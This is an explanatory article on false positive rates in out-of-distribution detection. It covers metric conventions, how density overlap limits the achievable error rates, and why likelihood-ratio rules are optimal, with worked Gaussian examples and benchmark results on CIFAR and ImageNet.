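# False positive rates in out-of-distribution detection when densities overlap, and how density-ratio rules lower them

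## What does an out-of-distribution detector decide, and how are its errors counted?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that do not come from the distribution behind a machine learning model's training data. Inputs from that distribution are called in-distribution (ID), and all others are called outliers. A standard classifier needs a separate check for outliers because it assigns one of its categories to every input, often with high confidence. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give medical diagnosis and autonomous driving as examples. A diagnostic model without such a check will classify an unknown disease as a known one, and a car should hand control to a human in a scene unlike any in its training data.

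For *OpenMIBOOD*, a collection of medical test sets, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) brain scans to tell cognitively normal people from people with Alzheimer's disease. Their outliers include scans of patients with stroke or glioma, a kind of brain tumour. Neither label fits a stroke, so the useful response is to withhold the label and send the scan to a radiologist. *ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) illustrates its detector with an example in which scans from healthy people and tumour patients are in-distribution (ID) and an Alzheimer's scan is the outlier. The same image can therefore be ID for one model and an outlier for another.

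Researchers disagree about whether an image is an outlier when its category stays the same and only its appearance changes. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) counts a blurred photograph of a dog as ID because a dog classifier should still recognise it. Gutbrod and colleagues count computed tomography (CT) scans of the same people as in their MRI data as outliers, because an MRI classifier can't be expected to read them reliably. Under the strict definition above, both kinds of image are outliers. Most standard tests avoid the dispute by taking their outliers from unrelated categories.

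A detector also does not judge whether the classifier's answer is right, since a model can misread even an ordinary Alzheimer's scan. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) compared fourteen uncertainty methods on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. They ranked the methods once by how well they separated outliers and once by how well they found the inputs on which the model made large avoidable errors. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.18 when the outliers resembled the training images and 0.04 when they did not.

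### Score, threshold and the count of errors

Most detectors compute a score $S(x)$ for the input $x$, where a higher score means that the input looks more like the training data. They accept the input as ID if $S(x)$ is at least a threshold $\lambda$ and flag it as an outlier otherwise. Developers usually have plenty of ID data but know little about which outliers the detector will encounter, so they set the threshold using ID data alone, most often at the value that accepts 95% of it.

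A detector can make two kinds of error. Flagging an in-distribution (ID) scan takes up some of a radiologist's time. Accepting an outlier leads to a diagnosis that may go unchecked. Yamada and colleagues therefore consider the second error more serious in medicine and want a firm limit on its rate, such as 5%.

Suppose a hospital tests a detector at three thresholds on 1,000 in-distribution scans and 200 outliers, all of known origin. The counts are invented.

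| Threshold | ID accepted | ID flagged | Outliers accepted | Outliers flagged | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 950 | 50 | 80 | 120 | 95% | 40% |
| Middle | 850 | 150 | 30 | 170 | 85% | 15% |
| High | 700 | 300 | 10 | 190 | 70% | 5% |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of ID inputs that the detector accepts, here 950 of 1,000 at the low threshold. The false alarm rate is the share of ID inputs that it rejects, which is 1 minus the TPR, or 5%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of outliers that it accepts, here 80 of 200. FPR95 is the FPR at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs, so this detector has an FPR95 of 40%. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) used the measure in this sense, and it is still in use.

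Each rate is calculated within a fixed group, so neither changes when outliers become rarer or more common, but the chance that an accepted scan is an outlier does. At the low threshold, 80 of the 1,030 accepted scans are outliers, nearly 8%. If the hospital had received only 20 outliers, then at the same FPR 8 of the 958 accepted scans would have been outliers, less than 1%. Estimating how many bad inputs get through therefore requires knowing both the FPR and the outlier share, the fraction of incoming inputs that are outliers.

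Raising the threshold lowers both the TPR and the FPR. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots every pair of TPR and FPR that a score yields as its threshold moves, and the three rows of the table are points on such a curve. The area under the curve, AUROC, summarizes it in one number. *In or Out?* (2023) interprets AUROC as the probability that a randomly drawn ID input scores higher than a randomly drawn outlier, with ties counting half. AUROC is 0.5 for an uninformative score and 1 for a perfect one. Joining the table's three points with straight lines gives an area of about 0.9.

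An AUROC of 0.9 sounds better than an FPR95 of 40%, yet both describe the same detector. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use, and can hide what happens at the one in force. Lotfi, Nikouei Mahani and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging with Normalizing Flows*, ran ten existing detectors on small medical images. The detector that uses the classifier's highest category probability as its score reached an AUROC of 85.5%, and a rival, ReAct, reached 87.05%. At the threshold that caught 95% of the outliers, ReAct flagged 46% of the ID images and the other detector flagged all of them. (The interval around that second figure runs from 44% to 100%, so the gap may be much smaller in another sample.)

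### Two meanings of "false positive"

Lotfi and colleagues call that share of flagged ID images FPR@95. Outliers are their positive class, as disease is in a medical test, so a false positive is an ID input flagged by mistake. Paplhám and colleagues use the same convention. It also changes the threshold, which is now set where the detector catches 95% of outliers. In the table that is the high threshold, where the detector flags 300 of 1,000 ID scans. A paper using this convention would therefore report an FPR95 of 30% for a detector that scores 40% under the other convention, and both figures would be correct.

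Few papers warn the reader that FPR@95 has two versions. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) traces both through the literature and finds that papers cite one another's results while switching between versions without explanation. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) uses "false negative rate" for the share of ID inputs flagged when 95% of outliers are caught, and notes that an earlier paper called the same quantity FPR@95. Gutbrod and colleagues mix the two versions by stating that outliers are their positive class, then defining FPR@95 at the point where the detector classifies 95% of the ID data correctly, which treats ID data as the positive class.

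From here on, a false positive is an outlier accepted as ID, and a false alarm is an ID input flagged as an outlier. AUROC is the same whichever class is called positive, because it is the probability that an ID input scores higher than an outlier.

### Density and overlap

The lowest achievable error rates depend on how much ID inputs and outliers overlap, which can be measured using probability densities. For a single number $x$, a density is a curve, and the area under it over any interval is the probability that $x$ falls in that interval. The same idea applies to images, but in many more dimensions.

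The example here uses two normal distributions from *Model-free Test Time Adaptation for Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced the AdaODD detector. ID values have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and outliers have mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5. (The paper writes the outlier distribution as $\mathcal{N}(2,1/2)$, and its reported accuracies fit 1/2 as the standard deviation, not the variance.) The outlier curve is twice as tall and half as wide as the ID curve, and its left side overlaps the ID curve's right tail. The curves cross at about 1.17 and again beyond 4. The outlier curve is higher between the crossings and the ID curve is higher outside them, though hardly any probability remains past the second crossing.

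Overlap is the area under whichever curve is lower at each point. *Measuring Distribution Similarities Between Samples* defines it as

$$\eta = \int \min\big(p_{\text{ID}}(x),\, p_{\text{out}}(x)\big)\,dx = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\int \big|p_{\text{ID}}(x) - p_{\text{out}}(x)\big|\,dx .$$

The overlap runs from 0, when the distributions share no region, to 1, when they are identical. For the two bell curves, the area under the outlier curve to the left of the crossing is about 0.05 and the area under the ID curve to the right is about 0.12, so the overlap is about 0.17.

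True outliers can overlap with ID data in the inputs a detector receives, even under the formal definition of OOD in *OpenOOD v1.5*. *OpenOOD v1.5* counts a distribution as OOD only if practically all of its probability lies where the ID distribution has practically none, but this definition applies to pairs of an input and its label, and a detector receives only the input. For example, a blurred picture 32 pixels wide might show a truck, which is a CIFAR-10 category, or a bus, which is not, so the same picture could be ID or OOD depending on its label.

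Scores can overlap more than the inputs they are computed from. A detector built from the ID curve alone would naturally score a value by its closeness to the centre, $S(x) = -|x|$, which ranks values exactly as the ID density does. This gives $-2$ and $2$ the same score, although outliers cluster around 2 and almost never fall near $-2$. As a result, the scores of ID values and outliers have an overlap of 0.27, against 0.17 for the values themselves. Scores always overlap at least as much as the inputs, because a score is computed from the input and adds no information to it. A better score can remove the excess overlap, but not the overlap in the inputs. Paplhám and colleagues point out that the ideal score is a ratio of the two densities.

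*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that many practical detectors lose information in this way. They use the internal features or outputs of a classifier trained only on ID data, and those features may not separate ID inputs from outliers even when the inputs themselves differ. Such a detector measures whether an input produces unusual features, which is only a proxy for whether the input came from a different distribution. The paper adds that the best way to measure distance between features depends on the outliers, which the designer does not have.

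### The nearest-neighbour score

Images have far too many dimensions for anyone to write down their density, so detectors need a substitute. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, use distance to stored training examples. They pass each training image through a trained network and keep the feature vector from the layer just before the output, a list of 512 numbers in their CIFAR-10 network. They scale each vector to length 1, so that only its direction counts and the distance between any two vectors lies between 0 and 2. A new image goes through the same steps. The detector sorts the stored vectors by their distance from the new vector $z$ and takes the distance to the $k$-th nearest, $z_{(k)}$. The score is the negative of that distance:

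$$S(x) = -\lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert .$$

The threshold is the value that accepts a high share of in-distribution (ID) data, typically 95%. Sun and colleagues chose $k$ from ten candidates between 1 and 5,000, using 50 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100.

The $k$-th neighbour is close where training features are dense and far away where they are sparse, so the score rises and falls with the ID density in feature space, without any assumption about that density's shape. The older Mahalanobis distance treats each category's features as a bell-shaped cloud, but Sun and colleagues found that real features fail a statistical test for that shape. Their own method requires only that outliers lie relatively far from the ID data. Overlap undermines this requirement, since an outlier in the middle of the training features has close neighbours and therefore a high score. Scaling also matters, and they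 report that plain nearest-neighbour distance on a standard classifier's features performs poorly.

AdaODD uses a variant. It averages over all $k$ nearest neighbours instead of looking only at the last, and multiplies each distance by a weight $s_{(i)}$ stored with that neighbour:

$$S(x) = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \lVert z - z_{(i)} \rVert\, s_{(i)} .$$

Every training feature has weight 1, so the score starts as minus the average distance. The weights matter only once the detector also stores inputs it receives during use.

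### Near and far outliers

To test a detector, researchers usually treat one whole dataset as in-distribution (ID) and draw outliers from other datasets that share no categories with it. The usual ID datasets are CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K. The two CIFAR datasets each have 50,000 small training images, in 10 and 100 categories respectively, and ImageNet-1K has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. *OpenOOD* (2022) gathered 35 methods into a test suite, and version 1.5 extended it to ImageNet.

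The suite sorts outliers into near and far groups. For CIFAR-10, it sorts them by image content. The near group consists of CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which also show single objects, and the far group consists of handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenery. The curators removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet pictures because they overlapped with CIFAR. ImageNet has too many categories for content to give a clear division, so Zhang and colleagues sorted its outlier datasets by how hard they were for existing detectors. Near outliers are therefore harder on ImageNet partly by construction. Neither grouping measures the area under the lower density, which nobody can compute for photographs, so "near" is only a rough stand-in for high overlap.

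## Why does a fixed threshold accept so many outliers when densities overlap?

A developer who sets a threshold from in-distribution (ID) data alone is choosing a region of inputs to accept. Call that region $A$, the set of inputs whose score is at least $\lambda$. The two rates are the probabilities that the ID and outlier distributions place on it:

$$\text{TPR} = \int_A p_{\text{ID}}(x)\,dx, \qquad \text{FPR} = \int_A p_{\text{out}}(x)\,dx .$$

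The developer picks $\lambda$ so that the first integral equals 0.95, without using the outlier density. The second integral can therefore take any value from 0 to 1, depending on how much of the outliers' probability lies in $A$.

Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024), in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, point out that the FPR can vary widely in use even if the ID data never change. They also warn against checking a threshold only once on a small sample of outliers collected in advance, because later outliers may be of another kind. In their simulation, ID scores have mean 5.5 and outlier scores have mean −6, both with standard deviation 4, and the outlier mean moves to −5 halfway through. The threshold that accepts 95% of ID scores stays at −1.08, but the share of outliers it accepts rises from 11% to 16%.

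### The running example

In the running example, ID values follow $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$ and outliers follow $\mathcal{N}(2,1/2)$, with 1/2 as the standard deviation. Zhang and colleagues, who introduced AdaODD, put the threshold at 1.96, the distance from 0 within which 95% of ID values lie. Write $\Phi(z)$ for the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. Accepting every value between −1.96 and 1.96 gives

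$$\text{TPR} = \Phi(1.96) - \Phi(-1.96) \approx 0.975 - 0.025 = 0.95,$$

$$\text{FPR} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{1.96-2}{0.5}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{-1.96-2}{0.5}\right) = \Phi(-0.08) - \Phi(-7.92) \approx 0.47 .$$

The threshold falls almost exactly at the centre of the outliers, so nearly half of them pass.

Now move the outliers to $\mathcal{N}(10,1/2)$, which Zhang and colleagues use as their well-separated case. The ID data and the threshold stay as they were, and so does the TPR. The second term of the FPR is negligible, which leaves

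$$\text{FPR} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{1.96-10}{0.5}\right) = \Phi(-16.08) \approx 2 \times 10^{-58} .$$

The same calculation works for any outlier mean. The table keeps the outliers' standard deviation at 0.5.

| Outlier mean | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 99.99% |
| 1 | 95% | 97% |
| 2 | 95% | 47% |
| 3 | 95% | 2% |
| 10 | 95% | 0% |

A developer who has only ID data cannot tell which row applies. In the top row, the detector accepts outliers at a higher rate than ID values.

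### Why the errors lie where training data are dense

The interval from −1.96 to 1.96 contains exactly the values where the ID density is at least 0.058. Thresholding any score that increases with the ID density gives an accepted region of this kind, so its false positives lie where the ID density is relatively high. The threshold rejects outliers in the tails but accepts those that resemble ordinary training data.

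Raising the threshold rejects more outliers, but it also rejects many ID values. To reject an outlier at 1.5, the detector must reject every value at least 1.5 away from 0, which includes 13% of ID values. To reject an outlier at 1, it must reject 32% of ID values. Half of these false alarms are on negative values, where they don't help catch outliers, and a rule that also used the outlier density could avoid them. The false alarms on positive values are harder to avoid because outliers occur there too.

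The nearest-neighbour score has the same problem with photographs. If an outlier's features lie among those of ordinary photographs of dogs, a threshold strict enough to exclude the outlier would also exclude many of the dog photographs.

### False positive rates on benchmarks

The pattern in the table also appears with real images. Zhang and colleagues tested the plain nearest-neighbour detector with CIFAR-10 as the ID data, using a network trained to place images of the same category close together. At the threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the detector accepted 2.4% of the house numbers in SVHN, 23% of the scenes in Places365 and 39% of the objects in CIFAR-100. The three tests used the same network, score and threshold, and differed only in the outliers.

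Two papers on controlling the FPR give wider ranges for the *OpenOOD* benchmark. Vishwakarma and colleagues give 60% to 96%, and Yamada and colleagues give 32% to 91% with CIFAR-10 as the ID data. Both papers use these ranges as motivation in their introductions and don't break them down by detector or outlier set. The ranges suggest that high rates were common but show little about how the rate varies with overlap.

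Both papers cite the first version of the benchmark and report its figures as the share of outliers accepted, but those figures may measure a different error. In version 1.5, Zhang and colleagues treat outliers as the positive class, so their FPR@95 counts false alarms, which are inliers flagged as outliers. If the first version already used that convention, the two ranges also describe false alarms.

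More recent figures avoid this ambiguity. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) define FPR95 as the share of outliers accepted at 95% TPR. They ran 21 detectors on each of eight classifiers, with ImageNet-1K as the ID data. The table gives the lowest FPR95 among the 21 detectors for an older network (ResNet-50) and for the classifier most accurate on ImageNet (EVA02-L).

| Outlier set | ResNet-50 | EVA02-L |
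|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 31.4% | 1.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 44.9% | 5.8% |
| NINCO | 59.4% | 16.9% |
| SSB-hard | 73.1% | 33.1% |
| IN1k-OOD | 63.7% | 48.2% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 80.2% | 65.0% |

The stronger network helps on every set, but much less on the hard ones. It removes nearly all the false positives on plants and fewer than a fifth on Fi-ImageNet-1k. *OpenOOD v1.5* similarly found in 2023 that methods that improved AUROC on far ImageNet outliers also improved it on near ones, but more slowly.

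Even these figures make the detectors look better than they would in practice, because Rozumnyi and colleagues picked the best detector separately for each outlier set. The best detector changes from set to set, so a hospital or carmaker that had to commit to one in advance would do worse. The SSB-hard result has a further problem, because EVA02-L had probably already trained on those outlier categories. They come from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection that was also in its training data. ResNet-50, which trained only on ImageNet-1K, accepted 73% of the same images.

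Fi-ImageNet-1k is the closest of these sets to a test of outliers inside the training distribution. Its images come from ImageNet's own validation set. When annotators rechecked all 50,000 validation images, they assigned none of the 1,000 categories to 2,597 of them. Rozumnyi and colleagues had people re-examine these and kept the 655 that clearly showed something outside the categories. One shows a Denison barb, an aquarium fish, that had been labeled "electric ray". All 655 had once been accepted as members of an ID category and were collected in the same way as the ID images, so a detector can't exploit a difference in photographic style or source. None of the 168 combinations of classifier and detector had an FPR95 below 64.4%. With 655 images, the sampling error is under 4 percentage points, far too small to explain the gap between this set and the others.

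Some recorded false positives are correct acceptances, because several popular outlier sets contain images that show an ImageNet category. *In or Out?* sampled 400 images from each of eleven sets and removed those that showed an ImageNet object. After this cleaning, the average FPR95 of EVA02-L fell from 22.6% to 12.2%. On SSB-hard it fell from 33% to 24%, and on Species, a set of plant and animal photographs, from 40% to 15%. The cleaned samples are small, often around 200 images, but the rate fell on all eleven sets. Near outliers remain difficult after cleaning, though the original rates overstate the difficulty.

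Other detectors from 2026 show the same gap between near and far outliers. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) introduces a detector with an FPR of 70% on SSB-hard and 42% on NINCO with a Swin-T network, against 15% on iNaturalist. *TINS* (2026), a method that learns descriptions of likely outliers during testing, has an FPR95 of 62% on SSB-hard, 54% on NINCO and 0.2% on iNaturalist. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and CIFAR-100 as the outliers, its FPR95 is 31%. Figures from different papers are only roughly comparable, since the networks differ and FPR95 doesn't always refer to the same error.

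A second experiment by Rozumnyi and colleagues, using models that match images to text, gives some evidence of how much of this comes from the images themselves and how much from the scores. Among scores that use only the names of the 1,000 ID categories, the best had an FPR95 of 71.8% on Fi-ImageNet-1k with the model SigLIP2-g. They then added names of things that are not ID categories and scored each image by the share of its total similarity that fell on the ID names. The FPR95 fell to 51.3% when the added names were near relatives of each ID category generated by a language model, and to 6.0% when they were the true names of the 522 kinds of outlier in the set.

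Nobody would have that last list in practice, and the experimenters present it only as a lower bound. Still, the 71.8% and 6.0% results came from the same images and the same model, so the model's features contained enough information to separate most of these outliers from ID images. The scores based on ID names alone lost that information, which accounts for most of the overlap, at least on this set.

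### House numbers that score above the training images

A more extreme failure of this kind involves outliers that no person would confuse with the training data. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, recount a result by Nalisnick and colleagues, who trained a generative model, which estimates the density of any image, on CIFAR-10. The model assigned higher densities to the house numbers in SVHN than to CIFAR-10's own test images of animals and vehicles. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Class Ratio Estimation*, show the same reversal for PixelCNN, a model that predicts an image one pixel at a time. A PixelCNN they trained on pictures of clothing also assigned higher densities to handwritten digits than to clothing.

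The top row of the running example's table shows this for a detector that uses density as its score. A threshold low enough to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images will accept an even larger share of SVHN images. Yet the nearest-neighbour detector described above, which used a classifier's features, accepted only 2.4% of SVHN images. Whether a set of outliers lies far from the ID data or deep inside it can therefore depend on the score.

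Nalisnick and colleagues suggested that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with roughly the same mean and a smaller variance. Zhang and Wischik reduce the idea to one dimension. Let ID values follow $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$, let the model learn that density perfectly, and let the outliers have mean 0 and a smaller standard deviation $\varepsilon$. The average log density is then

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log 2\pi - \tfrac{1}{2} \ \text{ for ID values}, \qquad -\tfrac{1}{2}\log 2\pi - \tfrac{\varepsilon^2}{2} \ \text{ for outliers},$$

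which is higher for the outliers whenever $\varepsilon$ is below 1. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, a random ID value has a higher density than a random outlier only 30% of the time. The AUROC is therefore 0.30, worse than guessing, although the model has made no error. Low density is a good reason to call a value unusual for the ID distribution, but a value can be perfectly usual and still come from somewhere else.

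Zhang and Wischik argue that a lack of nearby samples does not imply low density, so SVHN images can have high density under a CIFAR-10 model even though no CIFAR-10 image looks like a house number. A CIFAR image consists of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). A standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions has its highest density at the origin, but nearly all its samples lie in a thin shell about 55 units away, because the region near the origin has so little volume. A point at the origin would therefore have a higher density than every sample and be close to none of them. Real images do not follow a normal distribution, so this example shows only that a point can have high density without any samples nearby.

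A third explanation is image complexity. Serrà and colleagues, whose work Zhang and Wischik summarize, observed that detailed images tend to receive low densities and plain ones high densities, and that realistic ID images are usually more detailed than the outliers. They correct for this by adding the number of bits a standard compressor needs for the image to the base-2 log density, which amounts to a density ratio. Another study in the same summary compared full models with models restricted to small patches of an image and found that both assigned similar likelihoods to outliers. This suggests that local regularities, such as neighbouring pixels having similar colours, account for much of the density, and house numbers share those regularities with photographs of frogs and trucks.

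The remaining possible cause is model error. The networks may never have learned the true density of CIFAR-10, because their architecture favours some patterns over others (their "inductive bias"). In 2022, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues listed this among the proposed explanations and considered the fundamental reasons not fully understood. Zhang and Wischik think the result needs no special explanation from deep learning. Their one-dimensional example proves that a perfect density can fail, but it can't establish that PixelCNN's density is close to perfect. Several of these causes could also operate at once.

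The remedy depends on which explanation is correct. If model error causes the false positives, a more accurate density model should push SVHN images below the threshold. If the SVHN distribution really does lie inside that of CIFAR-10, a more accurate model would still accept them, and the detector would need a score that also accounts for where outliers are common.

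## How low can the false positive rate go, and why does a density ratio reach it?

The density ratio is a score that takes account of outliers as well as ID data:

$$r(x) = \frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{ID}}(x)} .$$

A ratio rule flags $x$ as an outlier when $r(x)$ exceeds a cutoff $c$ and accepts it otherwise. In 1933 Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that, when both densities are known, the ratio rule has the lowest FPR among all rules with the same TPR. This result is called the Neyman–Pearson lemma, and statisticians usually call the ratio a likelihood ratio.

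The lemma holds at every TPR so, as Paplhám and colleagues note, no other score has a higher ROC curve at any point, and none has a higher AUROC. Only the ratio's ranking of inputs matters, so its logarithm works equally well.

### Why no other rule can do better

The proof compares two rules with the same TPR on the inputs where they disagree. Let $F$ be the set of inputs that the ratio rule flags and $G$ the set that a rival rule flags. Inputs that both rules flag, or both accept, don't affect the comparison. That leaves $F \setminus G$, which only the ratio rule flags, and $G \setminus F$, which only the rival flags. Because the TPRs are equal, these two sets have the same ID probability.

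They differ in how many outliers they contain. In $F \setminus G$ the outlier density is more than $c$ times the ID density at every input, and in $G \setminus F$ it is at most $c$ times the ID density. Therefore

$$P_{\text{out}}(F \setminus G) \;\ge\; c\,P_{\text{ID}}(F \setminus G) \;=\; c\,P_{\text{ID}}(G \setminus F) \;\ge\; P_{\text{out}}(G \setminus F).$$

The ratio rule flags at least as many outliers as the rival rule, so its FPR is no higher. This also holds if the rival has a higher TPR, because the rival then flags less ID probability and the equals sign in the middle becomes "at least".

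*Accelerating Discovery* (2026), a paper on reusing the results of particle physics experiments, derives the same rule by weighing false alarms against caught outliers. Flagging a small region around $x$ catches outliers in proportion to $p_{\text{out}}(x)$ and causes false alarms in proportion to $p_{\text{ID}}(x)$. If one unit of false alarms counts as much as $c$ units of caught outliers, flagging is worthwhile exactly where $p_{\text{out}}(x) - c\,p_{\text{ID}}(x)$ is positive, which is where the ratio $p_{\text{out}}(x)/p_{\text{ID}}(x)$ exceeds $c$.

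### The ratio in the running example

With ID values from $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$ and outliers from $\mathcal{N}(2,1/2)$, the logarithm of the ratio is

$$\ln r(x) = \ln 2 - \frac{(x-2)^2}{2 \times 0.25} + \frac{x^2}{2} = \ln 2 - 1.5x^2 + 8x - 8 .$$

This is a parabola that opens downwards, so the best rule flags an interval. The peak is at $x = 8/3$, or about 2.67, where the outlier density is 29 times the ID density. The peak lies to the right of the outliers' mean because the ID density is still falling there.

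For a TPR of 95%, the cutoff is about 6 and the flagged interval runs from about 1.64 to 3.69. The rule accepts the outliers on either side of it:

$$\text{FPR} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{1.644-2}{0.5}\right) + 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{3.69-2}{0.5}\right) \approx 0.238 + 0.0004 \approx 0.24 .$$

The fixed threshold at 1.96 has an FPR of 47% at the same TPR, so the ratio rule halves the number of accepted outliers without rejecting more inliers. AUROC rises much less, from 0.93 for the score $-|x|$ to 0.96 for the ratio.

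The improvement comes from the kind of exchange used in the proof. Both rules flag the values between 1.96 and 3.69. Half of the fixed rule's false alarms come from also flagging values below −1.96, which include 2.5% of ID values and practically no outliers. The ratio rule instead flags values between 1.64 and 1.96, which also include 2.5% of ID values but 23% of the outliers.

The ratio rule accepts $x = 5$, a value that ID data almost never produce, because outliers produce it even more rarely. The ID density there is about 120 times the outlier density. Accepting $x = 5$ is right if the two distributions in the ratio are the only possible sources, but the lemma doesn't cover a third. If the outliers came from $\mathcal{N}(10,1/2)$ instead, the same rule would accept practically all of them, while the fixed threshold would reject them all.

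A designer who is unsure of the outlier distribution might therefore prefer to flag everything above 1.645. In the running example, this simpler rule also has a TPR of 95%, and its FPR is only about 0.03 percentage points higher. It would catch outliers around 10 but still accept nearly every outlier around −2.

### A better ordering and a moved threshold

A better score lowers the FPR at the same TPR because it orders the inputs better. Raising the threshold on the old score also lowers the FPR, but it rejects more ID inputs. The table shows both effects in the running example, and its last column gives the sum of the false alarm rate and the FPR.

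| Values flagged | TPR | FPR | Sum of the two error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below −1.96 or above 1.96 | 95% | 47% | 52% |
| 1.64 to 3.69 (ratio above 6) | 95% | 24% | 29% |
| Above 1.35 | 91% | 10% | 19% |
| 1.17 to 4.16 (ratio above 1) | 88% | 5% | 17% |
| Below −1.35 or above 1.35 | 82% | 10% | 27% |

The threshold of 1.35 comes from the AdaODD paper. Zhang and colleagues use it to show what a detector could gain from an estimate of the outlier distribution. They say that lowering the threshold from 1.96 to 1.35 raises outlier detection by 40 percentage points and lowers ID accuracy by 4 points. The 4-point figure compares two different kinds of rule, because the 95% accuracy at 1.96 counts false alarms on both sides of 0 and the 91% at 1.35 counts only those on the right. A detector that flags only large values accepts 97.5% of ID values at 1.96, so it loses about 6 points when its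 threshold moves to 1.35. The gain in outlier detection is closer to 37 points.

For that one-sided detector, the whole gain comes from moving the threshold, because the order of the values stays the same. Compared with the two-sided rule, about 23 points of the 37-point drop in FPR come from the better ordering, and the other 14 come from letting the TPR fall from 95% to 91%. Moving the threshold to 1.35 on both sides would also give an FPR of 10%, but the detector would accept only 82% of ID values. Knowing which side the outliers are on therefore raises the TPR by 9 points here at the same FPR.

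Comparing detectors at equal TPR, as FPR95 does, removes the effect of a moved threshold.

Where to put the cutoff depends on the costs of the two errors. Paplhám and colleagues show that if a designer weights the false alarm rate by $c_1$ and the FPR by $c_2$, the best cutoff is $c_1/c_2$. The weights must reflect how common outliers are as well as how much harm each error does. Zhang and Wischik give the probability that an input is an outlier when a fraction $\alpha$ of all inputs are outliers:

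$$P(\text{outlier} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{1-\alpha}{\alpha\, r(x)}} .$$

An input with a ratio at the cutoff of 6 has a 50% chance of being an outlier when one input in seven is an outlier. When only 1% of inputs are outliers, even an input with the highest ratio in the running example, 29, has a 23% chance of being an outlier, so a detector that minimized the number of mistakes would flag nothing. If missing an outlier did 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, the best cutoff at that 1% share would be about 5. The outlier share changes the best cutoff in these cases, but the ratio remains the right score.

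### The floor set by overlap

Overlap limits how far the two error rates can fall together. A rule must either flag or accept each value $x$. Flagging adds $p_{\text{ID}}(x)$ to the false alarm rate, and accepting adds $p_{\text{out}}(x)$ to the FPR, so the cheaper choice adds whichever density is lower. Summed over all values, this gives

$$(1 - \text{TPR}) + \text{FPR} \;\ge\; \int \min\big(p_{\text{ID}}(x),\, p_{\text{out}}(x)\big)\,dx .$$

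The right-hand side is the overlap, about 0.17 in the running example. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023), a set of mathematical notes, proves the inequality and shows that a ratio rule with cutoff 1 attains the minimum. In the example, this rule flags values between 1.17 and 4.16, the two points where the density curves cross. Its false alarm rate is about 12% and its FPR about 5%. *When Is a Relevance Threshold Statistically Resolvable?* (2026) gives the same minimum for rules that flag an input with some probability between 0 and 1, so randomizing the decision doesn't lower it.

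The score $-|x|$ has a higher floor because its overlap is 0.27, and thresholds at $x$ values of about −1.33 and 1.33 reach that floor. Getting below 0.17 would require another measurement, such as a second kind of scan.

The floor applies to the sum of the error rates, so a detector can still reach any FPR by flagging enough inputs. At a TPR of 95%, the inequality implies only that the FPR is at least 12%, and the true minimum is twice that. The ratio rule gives the exact maximum TPR under a stricter FPR limit. In the running example, that maximum is 88% for an FPR limit of 5% and about 80% for a limit of 1%.

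In a simpler case, if ID values and outliers are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and means $d$ apart, the formula in *When Is a Relevance Threshold Statistically Resolvable?* gives their overlap as $2\Phi(-d/2)$. For both error rates to be 5%, the means would have to be about 3.3 standard deviations apart.

Lower bounds that are easier to calculate than the overlap can be too weak to help. *High-Dimensional Statistics* bounds the sum of the errors from below by $1 - \sqrt{\text{KL}}$, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log ratio of the two densities under one of them. In the running example, the KL divergence of the outlier density from the ID density is about 2.3, so the bound is negative, although the true minimum is 0.17.

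### When the ID density is enough

A detector can reach the best possible ROC curve from the ID density alone if outliers are spread evenly over the region in question. In that case $p_{\text{out}}$ is a constant and the ratio is that constant divided by $p_{\text{ID}}(x)$, so ranking inputs from low to high ID density is the same as ranking them from high to low ratio. Christopher Bishop interpreted density thresholds this way in 1994. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) extend the argument to the whole ROC curve in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*.

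If the outliers in the running example were spread evenly between −10 and 10, the density rule, with its fixed thresholds at −1.96 and 1.96, would be the best possible at a TPR of 95%. Some outliers would still fall among the ID data, and the FPR would be about 20%, because the accepted interval covers $3.92/20$ of the outliers' range.

The argument does not require the outlier density to be strictly uniform. Järve and colleagues show that it must be the same at all inputs that share an ID density. The actual outliers of the running example fail this condition, because −2 and 2 have the same ID density but the outlier density at 2 is about $10^{14}$ times as high. The ratio of outlier density to ID density must also fall as the ID density rises. With a narrow outlier density centred on 0, as in the earlier example, the ratio rises with the ID density, so a density score ranks inputs backwards.

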